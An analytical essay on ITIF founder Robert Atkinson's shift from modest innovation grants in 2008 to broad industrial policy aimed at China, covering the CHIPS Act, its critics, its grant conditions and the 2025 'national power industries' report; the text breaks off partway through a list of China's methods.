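# ITIF and other pro-industrial-policy think tanks on a US strategy for AI

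## ITIF, Robert Atkinson and the idea of favoring some industries, 2006–2020

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington, D.C., think tank that works on technology and economic policy. Robert Atkinson founded it in 2006 and led it for twenty years. Over that time he became a persistent advocate of industrial policy, government action meant to change a country's mix of industries rather than to help business in general.

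Government spending on university research, schools or roads helps whatever firms happen to use them, whether the country ends up making microchips or selling insurance. Paying a company to build a chip factory at home favors a particular industry. Few people in Washington object to public money for research and schools, but many object to subsidies for chosen industries, arguing that officials choose badly and that the firms with the best lobbyists collect the money. Atkinson began near the uncontroversial end of this range and moved well into the contested part over about a dozen years.

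### The organization and its founder

According to ITIF's biographical page *Robert D. Atkinson*, Atkinson earned a doctorate in city and regional planning and worked as a project director at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. He then became the first executive director of the Rhode Island Economic Policy Council, where he drafted a development strategy for the state. Planning for a small state's economy means asking which employers it can attract and keep, and Atkinson later asked much the same question about the whole country. Before founding ITIF, he was vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, where he ran a project on technology and the "new economy" and wrote about broadband, research tax policy and offshoring. MapLight's *Facebook, Google and Amazon Pour Money Into Policy Shops* calls that institute a pro-business think tank that regularly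 holds briefings for Democratic officials.

ITIF presents itself as nonpartisan. It says on its website that it has a "considered faith in markets", and it wants large corporations to compete under relatively few restrictions, but it also wants "limited, but smart state action", including help for key industries of the future. Its policy centers reflect both positions. The Center for Data Innovation promotes wider use of data and has pressed for more federal support of the US AI industry. The Hamilton Center on Industrial Strategy argues for what ITIF calls "national developmentalism", a policy of building up advanced industries so that they lead in world markets. ITIF also claims credit for a good deal of legislation, from a 2014 law that set up a network of manufacturing research institutes to part of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Such claims are weak evidence of influence, since many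 groups usually push for the same law.

Daniel Castro succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF on May 4, 2026. Castro joined ITIF in 2007, previously directed the Center for Data Innovation, and specializes in AI governance and Internet policy. Atkinson is now a senior fellow and still writes often about China and American industry.

### Who pays for ITIF

ITIF's *Our Supporters*, an undated list of those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic. It also includes the chip companies Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Samsung, Texas Instruments and TSMC, as well as the Semiconductor Industry Association. Other supporters include drugmakers, telephone companies, railroads and a few family foundations. The list gives no amounts. ITIF has also received money from funders with no products to sell. Hewlett Foundation's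 *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a two-year grant of $100,000, partly for a new fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy.

Critics have emphasized ITIF's corporate funding. In February 2017, after ITIF complained that journalists had grown too gloomy about technology, a writer for Gizmodo Australia went through tax filings for 2011 to 2014. Over those years, ITIF had received $220,000 from the cable industry's trade association, $235,000 from the wireless industry's, about $199,000 from the Information Technology Industry Council and $174,000 from the film studios' association. The writer pointed out that ITIF had attacked city-owned broadband networks, which the cable companies also oppose. An ITIF spokesperson replied that no supporter provided more than a single-digit percentage of the budget and that donors had no say in its analysis, much as a newspaper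 separates advertising from editorial.

The first half of that reply only partly addresses the critics' question, because even if no donor dominates, twenty companies with the same interest in light regulation could together supply most of the budget. Outsiders cannot easily check the second half, but on antitrust ITIF's positions do coincide with its donors' interests. Gizmodo's *Here’s Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks Asking Congress to Reconsider This*, from June 2021, lists ITIF among 13 groups that urged the House Judiciary Committee to reject two bills aimed at the largest online platforms. Amazon, Facebook and Google were among ITIF's supporters at the time.

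ITIF's views and its donors' interests also coincide on industrial policy, because subsidies for chip factories would go to companies like Intel and TSMC. This doesn't prove that the donors bought ITIF's views, and Atkinson has complained in print that large American companies are now global in outlook and do too little for their own country's competitiveness. Still, the donor list is a good reason to look harder at proposals that would pay donors.

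### 2008: support for innovation anywhere

The early version of the argument is in a plan that Atkinson wrote with Howard Wial of the Brookings Institution, a large centrist think tank. ITIF and Brookings published it jointly in April 2008. Atkinson and Wial wanted Congress to create a National Innovation Foundation.

They began by arguing that growth in living standards depends on innovation, by which they meant the creation and adoption of new products, services, technologies and business models. As low-wage countries took on more routine work, they argued, a high-wage country had to keep innovating to stay ahead. They thought the United States was losing ground, because its share of the world's domestic research and development (R&D) spending had fallen from 46 percent in 1986 to 37 percent in 2003.

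Atkinson and Wial also argued that markets alone would produce too little research. A firm that develops something new cannot keep all of the benefit, because competitors learn from it and customers gain from it. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers. Firms ignore them when deciding how much to invest, so they do less research than would be best for society. Atkinson and Wial added that companies were moving away from the research with the widest benefits. Between 1991 and 2003, 7.3 percentage points of corporate R&D spending shifted from basic and applied research to development, the work closest to a finished product.

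The third step in the argument was that foreign governments spent more on innovation relative to the size of their economies. Finland's innovation agency, Tekes, had 300 staff and a budget of $560 million. The US government would have had to spend $34 billion a year to match that in proportion to its economy. It spent $2.7 billion on its principal innovation programs in 2006, or 0.02 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with 0.04 percent in Japan and 0.07 percent in Sweden. They concluded from all this that Washington should act.

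The spillover argument is standard economics, and many opponents of industrial policy accept it. The foreign comparison is weaker because it shows that other governments spent more, but not that the spending made their countries rich. Atkinson and Wial gave much of the credit for Finland's rise to the phone maker Nokia, whose handset business collapsed within a few years.

The proposal was modest. The foundation would have started with $1 billion a year and grown to $2 billion, about a third of the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. It would have employed about 250 people, roughly as many as the scattered programs it would have replaced. Groups of at least five firms could have applied for grants for shared university research if they matched the federal money dollar for dollar. States could have applied for help with turning research into businesses, and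 regional clusters of firms for help with joint projects such as training. Other grants would have paid for centers to teach better production methods to smaller firms, including service companies as well as manufacturers.

Atkinson and Wial insisted that this was "neither a centrally directed industrial policy" nor a handout to corporations. That was a fair description, since they named no favored industries and any group of firms outside farming could apply if it organized itself and put up its half of the money. Firms that took the grants would have to do the research in the United States and promote production there, which was the only condition that foreshadowed what came later.

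Congress did not create the foundation. In October 2020, Atkinson was still showing advisers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, a table of national innovation agencies that listed "N/A" for the United States (Atkinson 2020).

### 2020: support for chosen industries

By then he was asking for something much larger and different in kind. In ITIF's *The Case for a National Industrial Strategy to Counter China’s Technological Rise* (April 2020), Atkinson wrote that public money for science, education, worker training and infrastructure was necessary but "woefully inadequate". Economists call these factor inputs, because every industry draws on them. He argued that a country could have excellent inputs and still lose the industries it most needs.

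Atkinson applied three tests to decide which industries to favor. First, the industry must belong to the traded sector, meaning that its output competes with that of other countries. Barber shops fail this test because they don't face foreign competition. The army needs doctors as well as drugs, but only drug production can move abroad. Second, the industry must not depend on American natural resources. Oil drillers that shut down when prices fall can start again later because the oil is still in the ground. Third, it must be an advanced industry, one that relies heavily on research and technical skill. Aerospace, semiconductors and computers, drugs, advanced machinery, instruments, vehicles and software pass all three tests.

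This report repeated the spillover argument and added an example. Suppose one technology earns 20 percent for its investors and nothing for anyone else, while another earns its investors only 10 percent but yields 30 percent to society as a whole. Investors will choose the first, although society would gain more from the second. Atkinson concluded that governments are well placed to "pick winners", but the example shows only that investors will pass over some projects that society would want. It does not show that an official can tell which ones, since nobody knows the social return in advance.

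Samuel Gregg of the free-market Acton Institute had written that no one knows which innovation will upend the economy next. Atkinson replied that the technologies that matter are not hard to name, because consultants, think tanks and government commissions keep producing nearly the same list, including AI, semiconductors, robotics, quantum computing and genomics. But if everybody has the list, private investors have it too, and the case for adding public money needs a different argument.

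It comes, I would say on the strength of his own examples, from the difficulty of getting a lost industry back.

 

Advanced industries depend on suppliers, skilled workers and know-how that many industries in a place share, which the business scholars Gary Pisano and Willy Shih call an industrial commons. Atkinson gave the example of Boeing. If the company stopped making airliners in the United States, its engineers would move to other jobs, many of them less productive, and tens of thousands of specialized suppliers would lose a customer. A later fall in the dollar, or an end to foreign subsidies, would not bring the network back. No single firm considers that loss when it decides to move a plant. Size makes the problem worse, because in many of these industries a company that gains market share can spend more on research and produce more cheaply, so a small lead grows into a large one.

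This is a better argument than the one about spillovers, because it gives a reason to care about particular industries and to act before they leave. The evidence for it in 2020 was mostly examples. Atkinson pointed to the telephone-equipment makers Lucent and Nortel, whose disappearance left Washington worrying about Chinese suppliers. He also cited trade in advanced technology products, where a US surplus of $4.5 billion in 2001 had become a deficit of $122 billion in the first eleven months of 2019. That deficit does not show how much productive capacity the country has lost, or whether a subsidy would have saved it.

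The remaining reason was national security. The Pentagon once bought enough advanced technology to sustain an industry such as semiconductors by itself. Atkinson argued that it no longer does and depends instead on companies that rely on civilian customers. If the US lost those companies, Congress would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more a year to maintain domestic suppliers for the military alone.

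The proposals were on a matching scale. Atkinson put the cost of restoring federal R&D to its 1980s share of the economy at about $100 billion a year, fifty times the largest budget he had sought for the innovation foundation. He wanted the money to follow a national strategy and to come with requirements to produce in the United States. He also asked for:

- a tax credit of 45 percent on business spending on R&D, worker training and work on global technical standards, and 25 percent on new equipment and software;
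- an industrial investment bank, and a fund to help companies in critical industries move production from China to the United States;
- a government unit to study the strengths and weaknesses of each advanced industry;
- a review of new regulations for their effect on competitiveness.

Atkinson opposed choosing individual companies or narrow technologies, such as one type of battery, because the government might well choose wrong. He also opposed state ownership and breaking up large firms. But he allowed an exception where a critical industry has only one company left, and he wanted officials to keep a list of firms "too critical to fail". The list would be classified so that the firms on it would not take reckless risks in the expectation of a rescue. Secrecy would also make it hard for anyone outside government to see whether a company had earned its place or lobbied for it. Atkinson responded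 to the general worry about cronyism by arguing that a policy can be done badly but doesn't have to be, and he cited the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as an example of one done well. However, DARPA funds research, so its record is less useful for judging how the government would manage factory subsidies.

China accounts for most of the change since 2008. The earlier plan presented Finland, Sweden, Japan and South Korea as models and mentioned China mainly as a place where American companies were opening laboratories. By 2020 Atkinson was calling China the greatest economic threat the United States had ever faced. Washington could pressure Japan in the 1980s because it was an ally, but China was a rival and far larger, and he doubted that trade pressure would make it give up its subsidies.

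The pandemic mattered more for timing. Shortages had shown the public how much medical equipment came from China, and Congress was writing emergency spending bills that might include an industrial strategy. In a statement in Security Magazine's *New Report Calls for National Industrial Strategy to Strengthen U.S. Industries*, Atkinson said that China had posed an unprecedented challenge "even before this pandemic". He still avoided calling his own program "industrial policy" because opponents used the phrase as an insult. Within a year he had dropped that caution too, calling for an "advanced technology industrial policy" in *The Case for Legislation to Out-Compete China* (Atkinson 2021).

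Other think tanks were also coming to favor industrial policy in these years, for their own reasons. In the center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded in 2021 and of which Atkinson is a member, supported it mainly to keep the US ahead of China in technology and military power. On the right, American Compass, which Oren Cass founded in 2020, wanted to use it to restore manufacturing and jobs that can support a family. On the left, the Roosevelt Institute wanted to use it to speed the move to clean energy and give workers a larger share of the gains. Atkinson was impatient with the focus on clean energy. He wrote in 2020 that it deserved support but was too small an industry to close the trade deficit, and that solar panels do not help win wars.

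## The CHIPS Act years, 2021–2024: free-market critics, the Biden administration and ITIF

### A proposed agency

In early 2021 the Senate was debating the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to give the National Science Foundation (NSF) a large new directorate for technology. Atkinson supported the bill's aim of competing with China. But university scientists wanted more money without more direction from Washington, and members of Congress from states with Energy Department laboratories wanted a share for those laboratories. By the time the Senate passed its version in June, the directorate had lost much of its planned budget, some of it to the scientists and the laboratories.

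That month Atkinson proposed a separate body in ITIF's *Why the United States Needs a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency*. He argued that no part of the government had the commercial strength of American industry as its main job. The NSF pays for research that scientists choose themselves, the Pentagon cares about defense, and the Commerce Department combines trade offices with the census and weather forecasting. The new agency, NAITA for short, would have five divisions:

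- Data and analysis would study the strengths, weaknesses and supply chains of each advanced industry, much as the Pentagon compares American and foreign military power. It would also pay statistical agencies to fill gaps. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, could no longer tell a foreign company's new American factory from its purchase of an old one.
- Advanced industry would manage subsidies for chip factories and grants to companies that bring production home from China. It would also fund research institutes jointly with industry, and at least one laboratory like Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, from which the chipmaker TSMC grew.
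- Emerging technologies would fund research in fields such as AI, quantum computing and robotics, through grants to start-ups, to universities that work with industry, and to larger companies that put up matching money.
- Innovation systems would deal with sectors where many kinds of firms have to change together. Atkinson's example was construction, whose productivity had fallen over 40 years while designers, builders and suppliers used incompatible tools and building codes varied from town to town.
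- Coordination would represent advanced industries in disputes inside the government and align federal programs with those of the states and allied countries.

ITIF wanted the agency to be at least as large as the NSF, which had about 2,500 workers and $8.5 billion a year. About $400 million of that would go to staff and offices, and the rest to programs. Atkinson called this modest, because at the average staffing of five foreign technology agencies, the United States would need about 50,000 people. Still, 2,500 workers was ten times the staff of the innovation foundation he had proposed in 2008.

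He also borrowed an idea from the economist Paul Romer. Firms in an industry often need the same research or training, but each would rather let the others pay for it. Romer suggested letting them vote on a tax on their own sales, perhaps 1 percent. If the tax passed, every firm in the industry would have to pay it into a fund that the industry controlled.

Congress did not create NAITA. It gave the NSF its technology directorate and left chip subsidies to the Commerce Department.

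### Choosing industries but not firms

An agency for advanced industries makes sense only if some industries matter more than others. *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (Atkinson, 2022) addresses whether they do. Its title comes from a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, the chief White House economist in 1992: "Potato chips, computer chips—what's the difference?" On this view, the government need not care what the country makes as long as the economy grows.

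Atkinson replied that a country could be in danger even if its economy grew and its trade was balanced. The United States could close its trade deficit by selling more oil, farm goods and wastepaper, but it would still depend on Taiwan for much of its chip supply. If China came to dominate chipmaking, it could cut off the supply of chips to American weapons makers in a war. In peacetime, Chinese makers of cars, aircraft and appliances would have first use of the best chips. General help for exporters might not prevent this, because it could strengthen many industries but not the most important ones.

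He therefore wanted two economic policies. Banks, shops, utilities and farms would stay under ordinary market rules. In aerospace, semiconductors, drugs and quantum computing, officials would weigh every tax, regulation and antitrust case mainly by its effect on American capacity. He wanted people who study particular industries to guide these decisions because he thought most economists had the wrong training.

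Atkinson kept his 2020 rule against choosing individual firms, with its exception for the last company in a critical industry. He added that the government should almost never try to build an industry from nothing, and should treat companies from allied countries like American ones if they produced or did research in the United States.

The distinction between industries and firms is much less clear in chipmaking than in theory. Only Intel, TSMC and Samsung were making the most advanced processors, so a program for that industry was a program for three companies, and federal officials had to decide how much each one got.

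### The law that Congress passed

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. Julia Pamilih, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, puts its support for chip manufacturing and development at $52.7 billion, with another $24 billion in tax credits. Of the $52.7 billion, $39 billion was for building and running plants, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Chamber Foundation CHIPS Act One Pager May2023* (2023). The tax credit covered 25 percent of a company's investment in a chip plant and its equipment. Companies that took grants had to accept limits on expanding in China. The law also authorized $200 billion for science, but later Congresses have to provide the money.

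ITIF had lobbied hard for the law. On July 20, 2022, it called on Congress to get the bill to the president within a week (ITIF 2022). Five days later, it was already seeking support for other strategic industries (ITIF, *CHIPS Act Is a Welcome First Step but Only the Beginning*, 2022). It told the Commerce Department that the law was a "tremendous step forward" (ITIF, *Implementation of the CHIPS Incentives Program*, 2022). In an article with Jeffrey Bean, ITIF vice president Stephen Ezell later put the law's passage first among the measures he had advocated (Bean and Ezell, *Policy Priorities for Sustaining U.S. Semiconductor Leadership*).

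Atkinson asked for the next steps in person on September 24, 2024, before the House Oversight Committee. In ITIF's *Testimony to the US House Oversight Committee* (2024), he summarized a 20-month study of ten industries. He rated China as near, level with or ahead of the world leaders in six of them, including AI, robotics and nuclear power. It still lagged in semiconductors, and its progress there was only modest. He asked for:

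- a strategy for advanced industries, with a larger tax credit for research, an industrial development bank, and a "Super Chips" credit that would extend the 25 percent chip credit to other advanced industries for five years;
- a National Competitiveness Council in the White House to coordinate the agencies;
- a training program to teach officials about Chinese technology policy.

Most of this came from ITIF's *A Techno-Economic Agenda for the Next Administration*, published that June with 82 recommendations for whoever won the election. The council was first on the list, whereas Atkinson's top priority three years earlier had been NAITA. ITIF also wanted $100 billion to $200 billion a year in new public investment and tax incentives. Even the lower annual figure is nearly twice the total of $52.7 billion for chips.

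### The free-market case

*Questioning Industrial Policy*, by Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu of the libertarian Cato Institute, made the most thorough case against these policies while Congress was still debating the chip subsidies. It began by defining industrial policy narrowly, as measures that support particular manufacturing industries, follow a plan for better commercial results than the market would produce, and keep those results inside the country. Lincicome and Zhu drew on Adam Thierer, a technology analyst later at the R Street Institute, who considered planning for "specific future industrial outputs and outcomes" central to industrial policy.

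Their main objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to use resources well is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Buyers and sellers pass it on through prices. Officials work from statistics about the past, and the market may have changed again before their program starts. Lincicome and Zhu cited the 1980s and 1990s, when US policymakers worried about Japan and drew up lists of critical technologies. The policymakers concentrated on established firms such as Motorola and failed to foresee how the internet would transform phones and computing.

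Atkinson conceded the point for individual firms. About 65 percent of venture capital deals lose money and only 4 percent return ten times the investment or more, so even professionals rarely find the winners. But he said strategic-industry policy aims instead to keep industries that the military and the economy cannot do without. This is a good answer to the question of whether to support chipmaking at all. No chip buyer pays extra to insure the whole country against a war over Taiwan, so market prices leave out much of that risk.

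A list of critical industries does not give officials the scattered knowledge, described by Hayek, that they need to decide how many plants to support, of what kind and at what price. In its 2024 agenda, ITIF wrote that "the problem is not so much knowing what to do" as finding people in the White House with the incentives and ability to do it. Hayek's followers would say that knowing what to do is the hard part and that ITIF took it for granted.

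The critics also expect firms to capture the programs. A subsidy is worth a great deal to the companies that receive it and costs each taxpayer very little, so only the companies lobby. The Cato Institute cites ethanol, clean coal and the law against underpriced imports as cases in which officials responded to years of failure with more money or protection.

Atkinson replied that politics shapes every government policy, and that professionals run programs such as Manufacturing USA, a network of research institutes shared with industry. He admitted that once the label "strategic" brings money, every industry will want it, and gave brewers as a hypothetical example. He asked the critics to help design better programs instead of opposing them all.

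This example has the same weakness as his earlier one, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, because research money gives companies much less to lobby for than factory grants do. His account of the Endless Frontier Act, in which laboratories and universities divided the budget among themselves, fits the critics' theory better. So does his plan to fill at least two-thirds of NAITA's advisory board from industry. Officials need to learn from companies, but the companies that know the most about chips also want the grants.

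### Fifty years of results

The best evidence on past programs comes from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which generally favors open trade. Hufbauer and Jung's *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020* graded 18 American efforts and found that industrial policy can save jobs, but often at a high cost per job. Import protection rarely produced a competitive industry, and choosing a single firm to advance a technology had inconsistent results. Research programs did best by far, with DARPA at the top. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations sees the study as a reason for caution, but adds that most skeptics do not claim industrial policy always fails.

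In reply to studies of this kind, Atkinson said that the researchers had set out to find failure, which does not address their findings. He argued more persuasively that a government program should take risks that private investors refuse, and so should sometimes fail. Critics often cite Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan guarantee, but the loan program behind it lost less than 3 percent overall. The low losses show that most borrowers repaid, but not that the loans created industries that would otherwise have gone abroad.

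He also objected to counting solar tax credits as a failed industrial policy, because buyers could claim them for imported panels as well as American ones. The objection is fair, but each side can strengthen its case by changing the definition of industrial policy, and Lincicome and Zhu's definition excludes apparent successes. They leave out the internet because DARPA wanted to link computers for defense work and planned no commercial network. They also deny that Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for COVID-19 vaccines, was a triumph of industrial policy, since Pfizer refused government money for development. Hufbauer and Jung count Warp Speed as a great success.

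The Peterson ranking supports Atkinson's 2008 call for matching grants for research better than it supports his position in 2022. It gives only limited guidance about grants for chip factories, which are neither research funding nor import protection.

Lincicome (2021) also questioned the need for a new policy. He told a House subcommittee that inflation-adjusted spending on basic research, applied research and development had all reached record levels in 2019, with private companies driving the growth. But a country can do a lot of research and still import the resulting products. ITIF's concern about Taiwan was where companies make chips, which research spending does not measure.

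### Conditions on the grants

Atkinson was soon arguing with the Biden administration as well. In February 2023 the Commerce Department published its terms for the chip grants, many of which the Tax Foundation lists. Applicants had to submit workforce plans and an "equity strategy" for disadvantaged workers, and the department would favor those that promised not to buy back their own shares. Those asking for more than $150 million also had to plan for workers' childcare and would have to share some of any unexpectedly high profits with the government.

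The following month, in ITIF's *What Kind of Industrial Policy* (2023), Atkinson accused progressives of using industrial policy for purposes that had little to do with China. He called his own version "Hamiltonian", after Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, who wanted the government to help American manufacturers. He wrote that this policy could consider income, race and gender but should not put them ahead of winning the competition in advanced industries.

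His examples of unhelpful conditions included day care and the limits on investing in China. Objecting to those limits is odd for someone who considers China the main threat. Two of ITIF's donors, Samsung and TSMC, have chip plants there.

People who disagreed about the subsidies themselves shared his dislike of the conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) pointed out that the law did not require many of them. It warned that applicants competing for limited money would treat every stated preference as a requirement, including the one for agreements with construction unions. Even American Compass, which supports industrial policy, called the terms "outlandish" in *The White House is discrediting its promotion of domestic semiconductor production*. The Cato Institute had already complained that wage rules, Buy American rules and environmental reviews raised the cost of earlier federal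 projects.

The administration defended the childcare rule as a way to get factories built and staffed. Commerce adviser Caitlin Legacki said the government was not asking companies for anything outside their "commercial interests", according to Axios' *Biden industrial policy faces a core tension* (2023). The White House's *ICYMI Experts Agree CHIPS Manufacturing and National Security Bolstered by Childcare* (2023) stressed that companies could fit their plans to local needs. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Yes/No*, the writer in favor noted that chipmakers call the worker shortage a bottleneck.

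Romer's argument about training may explain why companies would need an order to provide childcare even if it pays for itself. A company that helps more parents take jobs in a town also enlarges the pool of workers for its rivals, so each company may provide too little. ITIF accepts this reasoning for skills. Whether it also applies to childcare near chip plants depends on the town, and neither side produced much evidence on it.

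The Roosevelt Institute defended the conditions on broader grounds. In Marketplace's *Biden administration makes a long-term bet with its CHIPS plan* (2023), its president, Felicia Wong, called them a big shift in how government deals with business. In a passage that ITIF quotes against her, she argued that the state has a "necessary, appropriate, and central role" in deciding which industries rise and how they produce. Her colleague Todd Tucker wanted at least half of the effort to go to services, which employ more women and people of color. Atkinson replied that nobody will go to Mexico to get their nails done, so those jobs need a higher minimum wage and better productivity, not industrial policy.

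The disagreement is mostly about goals. People who want chips made in Arizona at the lowest public cost will see childcare as an extra expense unless it brings in workers, while those who think companies owe the public something for billions in subsidies will want the condition even if it raises the cost.

### Clean energy, antitrust and drug prices

ITIF's other complaints about the administration followed from the same view of what industrial policy is for. On energy, it accepted the need to cut emissions, and its 2024 agenda proposed a modest carbon tax. But it thought Biden's subsidies and mandates pushed people to adopt clean technologies too early. It wanted the money to go to research, demonstration projects and scaling up, until the technologies matched fossil fuels on price and performance and the rest of the world bought them unprompted. The weakness in this plan is that some technologies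 get cheaper mainly because companies make more of them, which requires early buyers.

Biden's appointees brought antitrust cases against the largest technology firms and tightened the rules for mergers. Andrew Schrank, in *Can Industrial Policy Still Do Big Things?* (Issues in Science and Technology), describes this as part of an attempt to reduce inequality before taxes and welfare payments by limiting the power of dominant companies. ITIF asked the next president to withdraw the 2023 merger guidelines and consider moving all antitrust enforcement to the Justice Department, arguing that only large companies can match the scale of China's subsidized firms. Hufbauer and Jung's findings give some reason to doubt this, since single-firm programs had mixed results and Warp Speed succeeded with several companies competing.

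The argument over drug prices was partly about patents. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the rights to inventions made with federal money. The government can "march in" and license an invention to others in a few circumstances, mainly when the owner fails to bring it to market. In December 2023 the Biden administration proposed that agencies also consider high prices when deciding whether to march in. ITIF rejected the proposal. It wanted the US government to press other countries to drop their price controls, which it said reduce the number of new drugs, and it blamed high US prices on the middlemen who manage drug benefits. Lower prices probably do discourage some research, but ITIF's drugmaker donors would gain from its position whether or not the effect is large.

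### What the law has produced

According to ITIF (2025), companies had announced $450 billion in American semiconductor and electronics investment since 2022, including 17 new chip plants. If they completed all of these projects, the United States could make nearly 30 percent of the most sophisticated chips by 2032, and at least 14 percent of all chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the overall share at about 10 percent in 2022. Even completing every project would therefore raise the American share of other chips only slightly, despite a large increase for the most sophisticated ones. Companies would have built some of these plants without the CHIPS Act.

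Results vary a good deal by site. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, and in March 2025 raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. Intel, which won the largest grant, started making its newest chips in Arizona in 2025, but its first plant in Ohio, originally due in 2025, slipped to 2030 or 2031. This roughly fits Atkinson's venture capital figures. Officials could see that chipmaking mattered but not which company would do best, so it helped that they had spread the money.

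The conditions have had less dramatic effects than either side predicted. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) judged that they did little harm and helped to make the policy politically sustainable. Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron all accepted grants, and Intel attributed its Ohio delay to weak demand and the need to manage its spending, not to the childcare requirement. But the Commerce Department did not complete its first award until September 2024, two years after the law passed, and it is hard to tell how much of that time went on the conditions and how much on ordinary bargaining over billions of dollars.

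Since then, the dispute has shifted to the Trump administration's handling of the law. House Democrats accuse the administration of undermining the program, and Representative Darren Soto of Florida says its tariffs make chip production more expensive, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race*.

The tax credit avoids many of the problems with the grants. Any company that builds a qualifying plant can claim it, so officials don't have to compare firms or negotiate over day care. That helps explain why ITIF wanted to extend it to other industries. But the credit also pays companies for plants they would have built anyway. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025 but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. This deadline rewards companies for breaking ground quickly, but a plant can still take a long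 time to finish, as in Ohio.

In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 percent in return for $8.9 billion, an arrangement quite different from the grants Congress had debated. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government took no seat on the board and dropped the profit-sharing terms attached to the earlier grants.

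Taxpayers now gain if Intel recovers, which is fairer than a gift. But the government also has a financial reason to favor Intel over TSMC and Samsung when it awards contracts or sets tariffs, which is the kind of entanglement free-market critics had warned about. Atkinson's own rules also count against the stake. He opposed state ownership, and Intel was not the last company left, because TSMC was already making advanced chips in Arizona and he had wanted equal treatment for allied firms that produce in the United States. Defending the stake as an exception requires arguing that the last company must be American-owned, a condition Atkinson had not included.

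## The national power industries argument, from November 2025

Atkinson called the Intel stake a bad decision because he thought it had weakened Intel, a company in what he now called a "national power industry". His criticism was not that the government had become a shareholder. The remark comes from *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve America's Strength*, a report of more than 130 pages that ITIF published on November 17, 2025.

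By then his case for industrial policy had changed. In 2008 he wanted more innovation because it raises living standards. In 2025 he conceded that markets might be best at raising income per person, but argued that they would not reliably produce power. He defined power as a country's ability to stop others from acting against its core interests and to impose its will on them.

The argument rests on four questions:

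1. Does the United States need to be the strongest country in the world, and in particular stronger than China?
2. Does that strength depend on certain industries?
3. Is China trying to gain on the United States in those industries, and able to?
4. Do China's gains come at America's expense?

Atkinson wrote that if the answer to all of these questions is yes, the country needs a new kind of economic policy; otherwise, existing policies will do.

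He doesn't need a yes to the first question, because a country could accept second place and still not want a rival to be able to cut off its drugs or chips. Even if the answer to all four questions is yes, that shows only that the United States has a problem, not that Washington can solve it at an acceptable cost. The free-market objection that officials choose badly applies here, but none of the four questions covers it.

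Much of the report concerns China's intentions. More than 100 American scholars signed an open letter in 2019 calling the fear that China would replace the United States as global leader "exaggerated". In response, Atkinson cites speeches in which Xi Jinping tells party members that socialism will defeat capitalism. He adds that even if the scholars are probably right, acting on their view would be disastrous if they were wrong. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but how far to take them depends on their cost.

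### Which industries count

ITIF sorts industries by how badly the United States would suffer if China cut off supplies and how hard it would be to restart production. Guided missiles are a military industry. Displays are dual-use because the same technology goes into gaming headsets and fighter cockpits. Car manufacturing is an enabling industry because it supports engineers and specialized suppliers that weapons makers also rely on, even though Americans could drive their old cars for years. Furniture and toys are nonstrategic.

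In ITIF's companion study, *US National Power Industries Are at Risk* (2025), research assistant Meghan Ostertag applied this scheme to all 970 industries in the government's standard classification.

| Category | Example | Share of industries | Share of workers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Guided missiles | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use | Semiconductors | 13.4% | 6.4% |
| Enabling | Cars | 8.4% | 2.9% |
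| Nonstrategic | Furniture | 77.7% | 90.5% |

An industry counts as military if more than half of its receipts come from Pentagon contracts. Other industries count as dual-use if they face foreign competition and make something on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods whose export the government may restrict. They count as enabling if they make listed goods but face no foreign competition, or if they make unlisted machinery or materials for other businesses. The rest are nonstrategic. Ostertag then moved some industries between categories by judgment.

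The classification depends a good deal on judgment. Wind turbines are machinery and cement is a material for other businesses, so both would seem to count as enabling under the rules, but ITIF calls them nonstrategic. The Commerce Control List is also an odd guide, since officials wrote it to keep goods away from adversaries, not to decide what the country must make at home.

The scheme leaves 216 national power industries, which is a lot to protect. Ostertag defends it by arguing that if everything is strategic, nothing is. She left out perfume makers, although they employ chemists, and tortilla makers, although their machine operators could work in weapons factories in a war. But ITIF's classification would still treat a bailout of automakers as strategic. A Washington Post op-ed that Atkinson quotes and attacks doubted that the government could stick to strategic industries instead of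 "bailing out failing automakers with politically powerful unions".

Atkinson ranks the categories, with military industries first and enabling ones last, but the ranking doesn't help an official choose between machine tools and drugs, which are both dual-use. If Congress split ITIF's proposed $100 billion a year evenly among the 216 industries, each would get about $460 million, far less than the cost of one advanced chip plant. ITIF's *Assessing the Clout of US National Power Industries vs. China* (2026) has since added a "clout index" for comparing American and Chinese strength. Such an index can help show where China is ahead, but not where a dollar of subsidy would do the most good.

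The dual-use category also includes chips, drugs and advanced software, so it covers many of ITIF's corporate donors. However, a private foundation, Smith Richardson, helped pay for the research.

### China's method and its subsidies

According to ITIF, the Chinese Communist Party uses much the same method in industry after industry:

1. It attracts foreign companies by promising access to Chinese customers.
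2. It presses them to hand over technology, often by requiring joint ventures with Chinese firms.
3. It helps Chinese firms copy the technology and build on it. A 2006 program named 402 core technologies to master.
4. It reserves the home market for Chinese firms once they can supply it. An official catalog of car-battery makers included 57 Chinese companies and left out Samsung, LG and Panasonic.
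5. It gives Chinese firms large subsidies.
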